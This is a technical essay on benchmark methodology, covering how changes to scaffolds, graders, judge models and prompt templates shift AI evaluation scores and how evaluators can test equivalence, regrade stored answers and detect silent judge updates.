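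The mean shift also depends on which models the evaluator chose. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models through seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and calculated the interaction for each pairing. For GLM-5.3-Flash with the scaffold Goose, the interaction was +4.6 points, but leaving one other model out of the calculation reduced it to +1.9. An evaluator also cannot reuse an overlap from another benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds, with 1 as perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites.

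### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The interval for the mean in the five-model example, −0.6 to 6.6, includes zero, so a conventional test would show no significant difference between the harnesses. That result does not justify joining the two records without a correction, because the same data are compatible with an average shift of 6 points, and a small enough overlap will almost always give a nonsignificant result. Liu and Han calculated that with their 45 hard tasks they would miss a 13-point difference between two scaffolds about half the time. With 445 tasks they could expect to detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five.

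An equivalence test requires the evaluator to show that the harnesses agree. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest shift that would do no harm, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method, known as TOST, uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval is inside the margin. In the example that interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8, so with a margin of ±5 points the evaluator can't claim equivalence. Testing more models might narrow the interval enough to decide.

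The equivalence margin depends on what people will do with the scores. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used ±10 points because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. Paired tests found significant differences between the languages for four of 12 models, but none was above 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. That margin is sensible for checking that two sets of puzzles are about equally hard, but much too wide for deciding which of two leading models is better.

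Fixing the margin beforehand is also important, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that contains it. Liu and Han disclose that they began with ±10 points and tightened this to ±5 after running the large task set. Tightening is much less suspicious than widening because it makes the test harder to pass. But they chose 5 because it was roughly the smallest difference their tasks could detect, which is not necessarily the largest difference a reader could ignore.

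Equivalence on average doesn't imply equivalence for each model. If one model gains 8 points and another loses 8, the mean shift is zero, but neither model's new score is comparable with its old one. Liu and Han found that two of their scaffolds differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models, with a 90% interval well inside ±2 points, but for single models they could only guarantee a difference within ±5 points. For the other two pairs of scaffolds they reported no average, because a test showed that the size of the difference varied between models.

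Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items that a test of one model needs. Singh wrote it for comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself, but it works equally well for one model under two harnesses. If the two runs disagree on a share *p* of the items and the margin is *m*, then

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² · *p* / *m*²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it when the true difference is zero. The requirements below are for 13% disagreement.

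| Margin (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| ±5 | 322 |
| ±3 | 894 |
| ±2 | 2,010 |
| ±1 | 8,038 |

These numbers are minimums, because any real shift uses up part of the margin. Many benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond with its 198 questions, are too small for the stricter margins. Repeats can reduce the noise on each item, but the evaluator must then calculate the interval from the averaged results instead of using this table.

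Singh also shows why similar total scores are weak evidence that two models are equivalent. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between them and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Establishing equivalence within ±2 points would have required 2,730 problems. Singh then examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

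Harbor's parity rule has a related weakness. According to Harbor's *Adapters (Human Guide)*, the parallel runs are meant "to prove result equivalence", but the rule counts two sides as matching if the ranges of their run scores overlap, so that neither side's worst run beats the other's best. Noisier scores have wider ranges, so they pass more easily. Suppose that identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs on each side, two identical setups would fail one time in ten, and two setups that differ by 3 points would pass 38% of the time. With five runs on each side, the 3-point difference would pass 62% of the time, because extra runs can only widen the ranges. In an equivalence test, by contrast, extra runs make a real difference easier to detect. Harbor also has other safeguards, including several rounds of code review and a check that the reference solutions pass.

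### Choosing models that stand in for the rest

Medical laboratories also face the problem of the sixth model. They monitor their instruments with control samples, which are stable materials that they can store for a long time and measure repeatedly. When a laboratory changes its method, the control is informative only if it reacts to the change as patients' samples do, a property chemists call commutability.

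A control can lack commutability for mundane reasons, such as how it was processed. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, tested three reference materials for measuring metals in blood. The producers had broken up the blood cells, added metals and freeze-dried the result, so it was no longer quite like a patient's fresh blood. Linsinger and colleagues point out that commutability always refers to a particular pair of methods, so a material may behave like patients' blood when a laboratory moves from method 1 to method 2, but not when it moves to method 3.

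*Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) examined records from 661 times that laboratories switched to a new batch of chemicals. In 40.9% of 1,483 comparisons, the control's result shifted by a significantly different amount from the patients' results. Even among controls that shifted by less than one standard deviation, 37.7% failed to match the patients' results, so a stable control is weak evidence that patients' results are also stable.

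In an AI overlap, the rerun models serve as controls for the untested models. Openly available models are the most convenient controls because anyone can store them and run them cheaply for years. But they may be older or weaker than the models whose scores matter most, and they may format their answers differently or handle tools badly. Falcon-7B, for instance, would have been a poor control for Mistral-7B. And a model whose score shifts in line with the others' when the prompt template changes might not do so when the scaffold changes.

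Laboratories test for commutability by measuring the control and a set of patients' samples with both methods. An older approach accepts the control if it falls within the 95% prediction interval of the patients' results. Linsinger and colleagues object that this interval widens with the scatter among patients, so with enough scatter almost any control would pass. Harbor's overlapping ranges have the same flaw. Linsinger and colleagues used a newer approach, which fixes a maximum difference in advance. The control is commutable if the whole confidence interval for the difference is inside the limits, and not commutable if the whole interval is outside them. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With 42 patients' samples, most of their results were inconclusive, including all six for cadmium.

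An evaluator with five models should expect the same. Suppose the evaluator wants to keep model P, an open model that shifted by +2 points, as a permanent control. The other four shifted by an average of 3.25 points. The difference is −1.25, and its 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to 4.0, even without allowing for noise in P's own shift. With limits of ±2 points, the result is inconclusive, although P looks typical of the group.

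The overlap should therefore include a range of models instead of one trusted reference. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, a study from a clinical laboratory, recommends using pat
samples from across the whole measuring range, though laboratories have trouble finding them. The equivalent for a benchmark is a set of weak, middling and strong models from several developers, whose outputs differ in length and format. A model's ability does not reliably predict how a harness change will affect it. In *Harness-Bench*, stronger models varied less between scaffolds on one measure (a rank correlation of −0.73), but another measure showed hardly any relationship (+0.16).

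Training history can matter more. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained further on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without this training varied far less. If developers start training their models for a particular scaffold, an overlap from the year before will not include any such models. To keep converting scores, an evaluator would have to keep the old harness working and run some new releases on it as well.

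## Changing the grader: rescoring stored answers

Keeping an old harness working for new releases is expensive because every comparison needs fresh runs. A change that affects only the grader costs much less. The grader acts after the model has answered, so the evaluator can regrade stored answers, including those of models that are no longer available. A weather service can't remeasure past temperatures with a new thermometer.

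A model's answers vary from run to run, but both graders score the same answers, so this variation cancels out. The shift in a model's score on those answers is exact unless the grader is random. The evaluator also doesn't have to predict the shift of an untested sixth model from five others, because the new grader can score the answers of all six. Prediction is necessary only for models whose answers are missing, and it is hard because a change of grader rarely moves every score by the same amount.

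### Why the shift is not a constant

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The score counts the correct answers that the grader recognizes and the wrong ones that it lets through:

score = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

Suppose the old grader accepts 85% of correct answers and the new one accepts 98%, while both accept 2% of wrong answers. (The numbers are invented.)

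| Truly correct (*p*) | Old score | New score | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.9% | 30.8% | +3.9 |
| 60% | 51.8% | 59.6% | +7.8 |
| 90% | 76.7% | 88.4% | +11.7 |

The shift is 0.13·*p* because a grader that recognizes more correct answers raises each model's score in proportion to how many it gives. An evaluator who measured the shift on the weakest model and applied it to the strongest would make only a third of the necessary correction. A change in *f* moves weak models most, because they give more wrong answers.

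If *s* and *f* are the same for every model, conversion is still easy. Solving the equation for *p* gives

*p* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for screening tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. Putting the corrected score into the new grader's formula gives the new score as a linear function of the old one, which in the example is new = 0.02 + 1.157 · (old − 0.02). This widens the gaps between models' scores but doesn't change their order.

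The ranking of models can change when *s* depends on how a model writes. Suppose model X answers 80% of the questions correctly and usually follows the requested format, so the old grader accepts 95% of its correct answers. Model Y answers 85% correctly but often puts its answers in a box, and the old grader accepts only 80% of its correct answers. With *f* at 2%, X scores 76.4% and Y scores 68.3%. A new grader that accepts 98% of correct answers from both models gives X 78.8% and Y 83.6%. The better model moves from 8 points behind to 5 points ahead, and no formula based on the old score alone could have predicted this.

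Real graders differ by at least this much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that rule-based graders accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, so they err mostly by rejecting correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected for differences in language, formatting or notation.

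A model's ability can affect *s* too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based graders and found that they missed more correct answers as models got stronger, because only strong models solve the problems with answers too complicated for the rules to match. On one difficult dataset, the share of correct answers they accepted fell to 78%. An old grader of this kind therefore understates progress by more each year as models improve.

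### Math-Verify and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Its tests included 1,324 hard problems from mathematics competitions. The old grader looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader then converted the answer into a symbolic expression and compared it with the key. It missed answers that some models introduced in other words, could not convert intervals, matrices or percentages, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

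In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this grader with a more flexible one and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The post doesn't specify whether the models answered again or Hugging Face regraded old answers, but the software change was only three lines. Scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, or 61 more problems marked correct per model. On the two algebra subsets, the average gains were about 7 and 8 points, and a few models gained nearly 90.

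The average is a poor guide to individual model families. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, because both families usually boxed their answers and the old grader couldn't extract boxed answers. When a grader accepts practically no wrong answers, the score is *s*·*p*, so a near-tripling of the score means *s* nearly tripled. The old grader therefore accepted at most slightly more than a third of the DeepSeek models' correct answers. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, though its first four places stayed the same.

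*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because all its graders scored the same stored answers, eight for each of 500 problems. The prompt specified a last line in the form "Answer: X", but Qwen3's developers had trained the models to box their answers. The strictest grader accepted only the requested line and checked whether its text matched the answer key. A more lenient one also accepted boxed answers. Math-Verify, the grader that Hugging Face had adopted, checked whether the answer and the key were mathematically equal.

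| Model | "Answer:" line, compared as text | Boxes too, compared as text | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to be brief | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |

The larger model leads by 16.5 points with the strictest grader but trails by 6.4 and 1.8 points with the other two. An evaluator who had regraded only one of the two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

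The last row shows that the measured effect of training can depend heavily on the grader. The training was meant to shorten the model's answers without making them less accurate. Accuracy appeared to rise by 66 points with one grader and 8 with another, but to fall by 3 with Math-Verify. Much of this reflects a change in style. The trained model stopped boxing its answers and more often ended with a plain line such as "Answer: north", as the prompt had asked. Math-Verify could extract an answer from such a line only if the answer was a number or simple arithmetic. When the evaluators added a second pass for these lines, the trained model's score rose by 3.2 points, almost back to the original model's score. So even with the most lenient grader, *s* depended on the model's answering style, which training had changed.

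### CORE-Bench and errors that appear late

CORE-Bench Hard gives an AI agent the code and data of a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. The Princeton group that built it worked through each task by hand three times and set the grader to accept any answer within the 95% prediction interval of the three results. The interval allows for noise, but when all three runs gave exactly the same number, it had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only in a late decimal place. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one.

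The researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out these errors in late 2025, after running Claude Opus 4.5 with the scaffold Claude Code. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025), switching to the new scaffold, which required new runs, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The team checked the agent's answers to eight tasks by hand and accepted them all. It removed a ninth task because a dataset had disappeared from the web.

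When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%, and nobody noticed the problem. This may be because the effect is small at low scores. By the formula, the stricter of the invented graders above would lower the score of an agent that solves 20% of the tasks by only 2.6 points, or about one task in 45, but would lower the score of an agent that solves 95% by 12 points. Strong agents also find valid methods that the test's makers did not think of, which lowers *s* further. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, and that the rest needed a person to grade it.

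However, the team published a corrected score only for this agent, which the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists at 77.78% with automatic grading and 95.5% after correction. The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, has an automatic score of 62.22%. The lead is 15.6 points if both agents are graded automatically and 33 points if only the winner's score is corrected. Some of the runner-up's failures may also be grading errors, and regrading its stored answers would show whether they are.

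The correction was also one-sided. Rereading rejected answers can only raise a score, because it misses wrong answers that the grader accepted. Kapoor mentions such an error in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, which once counted empty responses as successes.

### A toxicity grader that changed without notice

Perspective API is a free online service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. For years, researchers used it to grade text from language models. Its operators retrained it from time to time, did not announce every update and did not let users call an earlier version.

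*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on HELM, a Stanford benchmark. HELM had added models over about six months and kept the scores each had received at the time. The researchers rescored the stored text of all 37 models with the April 2023 version of the grader. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, mostly by small fractions, and 24 ranks changed as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and from 35th place to 23rd. The scores of recently added models did not change on rescoring, so the old ranking had partly reflected when each model was added.

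The drift was much larger over a longer period. A widely used set of about 100,000 prompts had 21,744 toxic ones according to the scores published in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the set in February 2023, it had 11,676. Many researchers had used the published scores for the prompts but new scores for the models' replies, so their results mixed two versions of the grader. Papers on making models less toxic had a similar problem when they copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. A new method could then look better only because it was graded later.

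The authors recommend that a benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model joins. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model. For any model they can't rescore, they should add a warning to its result or remove the result.

### What happens when a new judge model takes over

Many developers expect each new judge model to be stricter than the last. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this on 977 student essays in Portuguese, marked from 0 to 1,000. The old and new versions of five judges each graded every essay three times.

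| Change of judge | Average shift (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Two of the new judges were more lenient and three were harsher, and all five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The two shifts for Claude Sonnet went in opposite directions, so an evaluator could not have predicted the second from the first.

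Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared more than average scores. They had old and new versions of three open judge models score machine learning research proposals, and the effect of the version change differed between pairs. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and the shift was in the same direction for weak, middling and strong proposals. An offset removes most of this kind of difference from the average score.

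The shift from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 depended on the quality of the proposals. On a broad pool, Gemma 4 was only slightly stricter, and the difference could have been due to chance. But it was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. A single offset would move the scores of one of these groups in the wrong direction, much as a correction measured only in April would have done to the July temperatures at Valkenburg. If a benchmark changed its judge in this way, the score gap between a weak and a strong model would widen even though neither model had changed.

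In the third pair, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, the newer judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read only the comments would probably not have noticed the problem. A transfer function can't correct this, because a score that is the same for nearly every proposal carries almost no information about quality.

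Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 calls on texts of known quality before adopting a new judge. They advise rejecting the judge if more than half of its scores are identical, rescoring everything if it changes the order of the texts more than a repeat run of the same judge does, and applying a correction if only the overall level of the scores has shifted. They chose the exact thresholds after seeing part of their data, then tested them on two further pairs. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rule correctly indicated a correction, but the shift was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 trial texts and 0.73 on the larger pool. With Gemma, the trial overestimated the shift instead. A small trial is therefore better for identifying the kind of problem a new judge has than for measuring its size.

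A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges with human verdicts on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a clear gain on two of the datasets, but none of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant improvement.

### Moving to a panel of judges

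Averaging several judges is a popular way to make grading steadier. Snorkel AI's benchmark Senior SWE-Bench grades coding agents partly on whether their work follows good practice. On July 30, 2026, it replaced its single judge with a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that the panel lowers scores by around 4% on average and is more consistent when it grades the same work twice.

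A reader can't use the 4% to convert old leaderboard scores into new ones, because the team also began running each agent three times and increased the number of ranked tasks from 88 to 95. The 4% is also an average, and Ehrenberg doesn't break it down by model. Three agents now share first place at 34.7%, so even a small difference in how the panel treats them could have decided the order. The panel may reduce any preference for a judge's own model family, since it includes judges from both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models hold the top places. The team archived the old results and advises people to use the new ones, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the two sets as one continuous series.

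Greater consistency also doesn't imply greater accuracy, since a panel can reliably give the same wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues had the smallest Qwen3 model vote several times on each case in a difficult dataset. The majority of five votes was right only 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote, because the model usually repeated its mistakes. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

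### Noticing a silent update

Most judge models run on a company's servers, where the company can change them without the evaluator's knowledge. A falling score could then mean a worse system under test or a harsher judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-graded answers in with those the judge normally scores. Because these answers never change, the judge must have changed if their scores drift away from the human grades. When Li secretly replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the system under test.

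The choice of statistical test matters because the monitoring never stops. Evaluators commonly repeat an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score. With so many tests, a false alarm is likely eventually, and in Li's experiments this happened in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's test accumulates evidence so that the total risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often someone checks.

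A scheduled comparison of two known versions is simpler. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed, on average, the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet judges, though a single calibration could still be off by 13 points in either direction. Calibration improved individual essay scores much less, reducing the typical error against the human grade only from 191 points to 160 across all 12 judges.

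### Checking the disagreements by hand

Regrading reveals how far the scores move, but it can't determine which grader is right. For that, somebody has to read answers, and the most informative ones are those on which the graders disagree. Suppose both graders have scored 1,000 answers from one model, and a reviewer then checks a sample from each group. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Verdicts | Answers | Reviewer's sample | Correct in sample | Estimated correct |
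|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 600 | 50 | 50 | 600 |
| Only the new grader accepts | 120 | 60 | 54 | 108 |
| Only the old grader accepts | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Both reject | 270 | 50 | 2 | 11 |

The score rises from 61% to 72%, and the whole 11-point shift comes from the 130 answers on which the graders disagree. The new grader is right in about 115 of them. The estimated number of correct answers is 722. From this the evaluator can calculate that the old grader accepts about 84% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, while the new grader accepts 98% and 4%. The new grader is better overall, but it accepts slightly more wrong answers, which the score alone would not show.

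The answers on which the graders agree should also be checked, because these groups are large and both graders may rely on the same faulty answer key. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 16.4% of the answers classed as wrong turned out to be right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In the example, if a sample of 50 from the 270 answers that both graders rejected contains two correct ones, the full 270 could contain from 2 to 34 at the 95% confidence level. If a sample of 50 from the 600 answers that both accepted contains no errors, the full 600 could still contain up to 40. The shift between the graders is known exactly, but the model's true accuracy is still uncertain by several percentage points.

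The reviewer should work from a written rule and should not know which model gave an answer or which grader accepted it. A second reviewer can show how often people disagree about the same answers. If the new grader is a judge model, the evaluator should also run it twice, to avoid mistaking random variation in its scores for a difference between the graders.

Each model needs its own hand-labelled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both scores with one shared estimate of the judge's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. A method that used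 a separate hand-labelled sample for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

Labelling for every model is expensive, and the correction is imprecise when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, a model that never answers correctly still scores 30%. If a model scores 70%, the best estimate of its true accuracy is 67%. By their variance formula, human labels on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers would leave that estimate with a 95% margin of about 8 points either way, even on an infinitely long test. That is too wide to separate leading models. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled answers of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the error.

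### When stored answers are not enough

Regrading requires the full answers, but many evaluators keep only the verdicts. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate each case, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. Their software entered "A" by default when it couldn't parse a judge's first verdict, and it stored neither the raw replies nor a record of which ones it had failed to parse. They therefore can't determine how much of the gain came from the debate, and they now advise others to store everything. The same problem arises when a harness saves only the part of a reply that its own grader uses, such as the last few hundred characters, or when a length limit cuts off a reply before the answer, as happened to Qwen3.8-27B under OpenCode.

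Saved files may not be enough to rescore an agent's work, because some graders also need a working copy of the environment. Environments can stop working over time, as in the CORE-Bench task whose dataset went offline.

Graders can disappear too. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Perspective API will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and its operators will not directly support migration to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn that this will leave benchmarks that nobody can update and results that nobody can reproduce. Evaluators who have stored old models' text can still rescore it with a successor, but they won't be able to score new models on Perspective's scale, and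 they can compare the two graders only on text that Perspective has scored before it closes.

Finally, stored answers were written in response to the old instructions. A model that wrote "Answer: north" because those instructions required that line may lose credit with a grader that checks for a boxed answer, even though it would have boxed the answer if instructed to. Regrading shows how the new grader scores the old text but not what the model would have written under new instructions, so an evaluator who changes the instructions along with the grader needs new answers.

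## Changing the prompt template: new answers from every model

When the prompt template changes, the evaluator can't reuse stored answers and has to rerun every model. This rules out models that their developers have withdrawn, and every measured shift again includes some random variation between runs.

The analogy with thermometers also becomes weaker. A new thermometer barely changes the air, but a model's answer doesn't exist until a prompt produces it, and a different prompt may make the model do different work, such as reasoning through a problem it would otherwise have answered at once. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a paper on judge models, treats typos, extra line breaks and synonyms as disturbances to one instrument, but a reordered or reframed prompt as in effect "a new measurement instrument" that needs its own reliability check.

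An overlap is still possible, but its value for other models depends on how similarly models react to a change of wording.

### Separators and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, for example by replacing the colon after "Answer" with a dash, capitalizing the word, or numbering the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. The largest gap they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

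A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a second layout. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues changed the wording instead, across 20 models and 39 tasks. One task asks for a word that "excludes" a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46 points, although the two models differ mainly in size. On 15 of 25 tasks, the researchers found two valid wordings under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. These pairs were the most discordant among roughly 200 wordings per task, so a typical change would alter the ranking less.

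### SafetyRepro: three models in 612 cells

The models in those two studies are now old, and each study varied only the prompt. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied several parts of the harness together and tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test social bias, ToxiGen tests recognition of implicit hate speech, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests.

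The four templates were a bare question, a version that casts the model as a careful and honest assistant, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, and a request to think step by step. The researchers combined these with three decoding settings (no randomness, or a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7), with zero, three or five worked examples, and with two scoring paths (extracting a label from a written answer, or comparing the probabilities of the possible answers). The second path doesn't choose words at random, so it needs only one decoding setting. This gives 36 setups for the first path and 12 for the second, or 48 per benchmark, except for CrowS-Pairs, which allows only the second path and has 12. Across three models, that makes 612 cells, each with one score.

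To summarize the results, Li and colleagues take two models, A and B, and count the setups in which A scores higher (*N*₊) and those in which B does (*N*₋). The minority-sign rate is the smaller count as a share of all the setups:

rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / *N*

In an invented example, A leads in seven of 12 setups, B leads in four and they tie in one. The rate is 4/12, or 33%. It is zero if neither model ever overtakes the other, and it can't exceed 50%. A related figure, more direct for a changeover, is the chance that different models lead in two distinct setups picked at random, one as the old harness and one as the new. Here that is 2 · 7 · 4 / (12 · 11), or 42%.

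The table gives the minority-sign rate for whichever pair of models had the highest one.

| Benchmark | All setups | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Orderings of the three models, all setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 of 6 |
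| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, all six possible orderings of the three models occur, so an evaluator could make any model come first or last by choosing the setup. One of these orderings occurs only at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, two setups picked at random would rank the worst-affected pair differently roughly half the time.

The rate counts a lead of one question as much as a lead of 20 points, so some of these reversals between closely matched models are probably chance. Li and colleagues accept that the rate shows only that reversals exist, not that they are large. But at least one reversal caused by the template alone is too large to dismiss. On TruthfulQA, with written answers, no randomness and no examples, Qwen came last with the bare question, at least 15 points behind the next model. With the detailed instruction, it came first or tied for first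 on each of three random subsets of the questions. The detailed template has a slot for the options and the bare one doesn't, so the two may not set quite the same task.

The researchers also split the variation in the written-answer scores by source. Differences between the models accounted for only 2% to 25% of it, depending on the benchmark, the overall effects of template, decoding and examples for 19% to 35%, and interactions for 41% to 54%. Some interactions are between two settings, such as template and number of examples, but many are between a setting and a model, and applying the same correction to every model cannot remove those.

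The scoring path needs separate treatment because changing it alone moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. Li and colleagues argue that one path scores text the model produced and the other scores a ranking of fixed options, and they don't call either path correct. The choice of path accounts for part of the 47.9% in the first row of the table, since every combination of template and examples gave the same ordering when only probabilities were used.

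In their own first version, the software cut prompts off at 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and removed the end, where the question was. Long prompts with several examples could therefore reach the model without the question. Fixing this and seven other faults moved single scores by as much as 51 points, raised Yi's average by 3.5 points and lowered the other two averages by 1 point or less. A longer template can thus shift scores for reasons unrelated to its wording, so anyone running an overlap should read a few prompts exactly as the model receives them.

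Li and colleagues limit their claims to what they tested. They ran three small models, compressed to fit on consumer graphics cards. Each benchmark had one fixed set of 292 or 295 questions, and they chose the setups by hand. The results don't show how often published rankings of leading models would reverse.

### Three packages and one nominal test

In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, including 300 questions, no worked examples and the same random seed.

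| Benchmark | EleutherAI's library | HELM | Inspect | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 |
| BBQ | – | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 |

Only two of the packages included BBQ. Each package drew its own 300 questions, so the sets may have differed, but scores from two random draws of that size would rarely differ by more than about 8 points. The larger cause of the score differences is probably what each package compares. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's library compares the probabilities of the full answers, HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the results, and Inspect compares the letters A to D. The surrounding text differs too. Li and colleagues could not say how much each difference contributed without rewriting the test inside all three packages. They conclude that publishing the settings is not enough for someone else to reproduce a score.

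A correction between packages would also have to differ by benchmark, because HELM's score was 23 points higher than Inspect's on BBQ but 6 points lower on TruthfulQA.

### Are current models less sensitive?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid grading. They tested seven models with 12 templates each. On the ARC Challenge science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when the harness compared answer probabilities, but only half a point when a judge model read written answers. With the judge, the average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a well-made rule-based grader was as steady as the judge.

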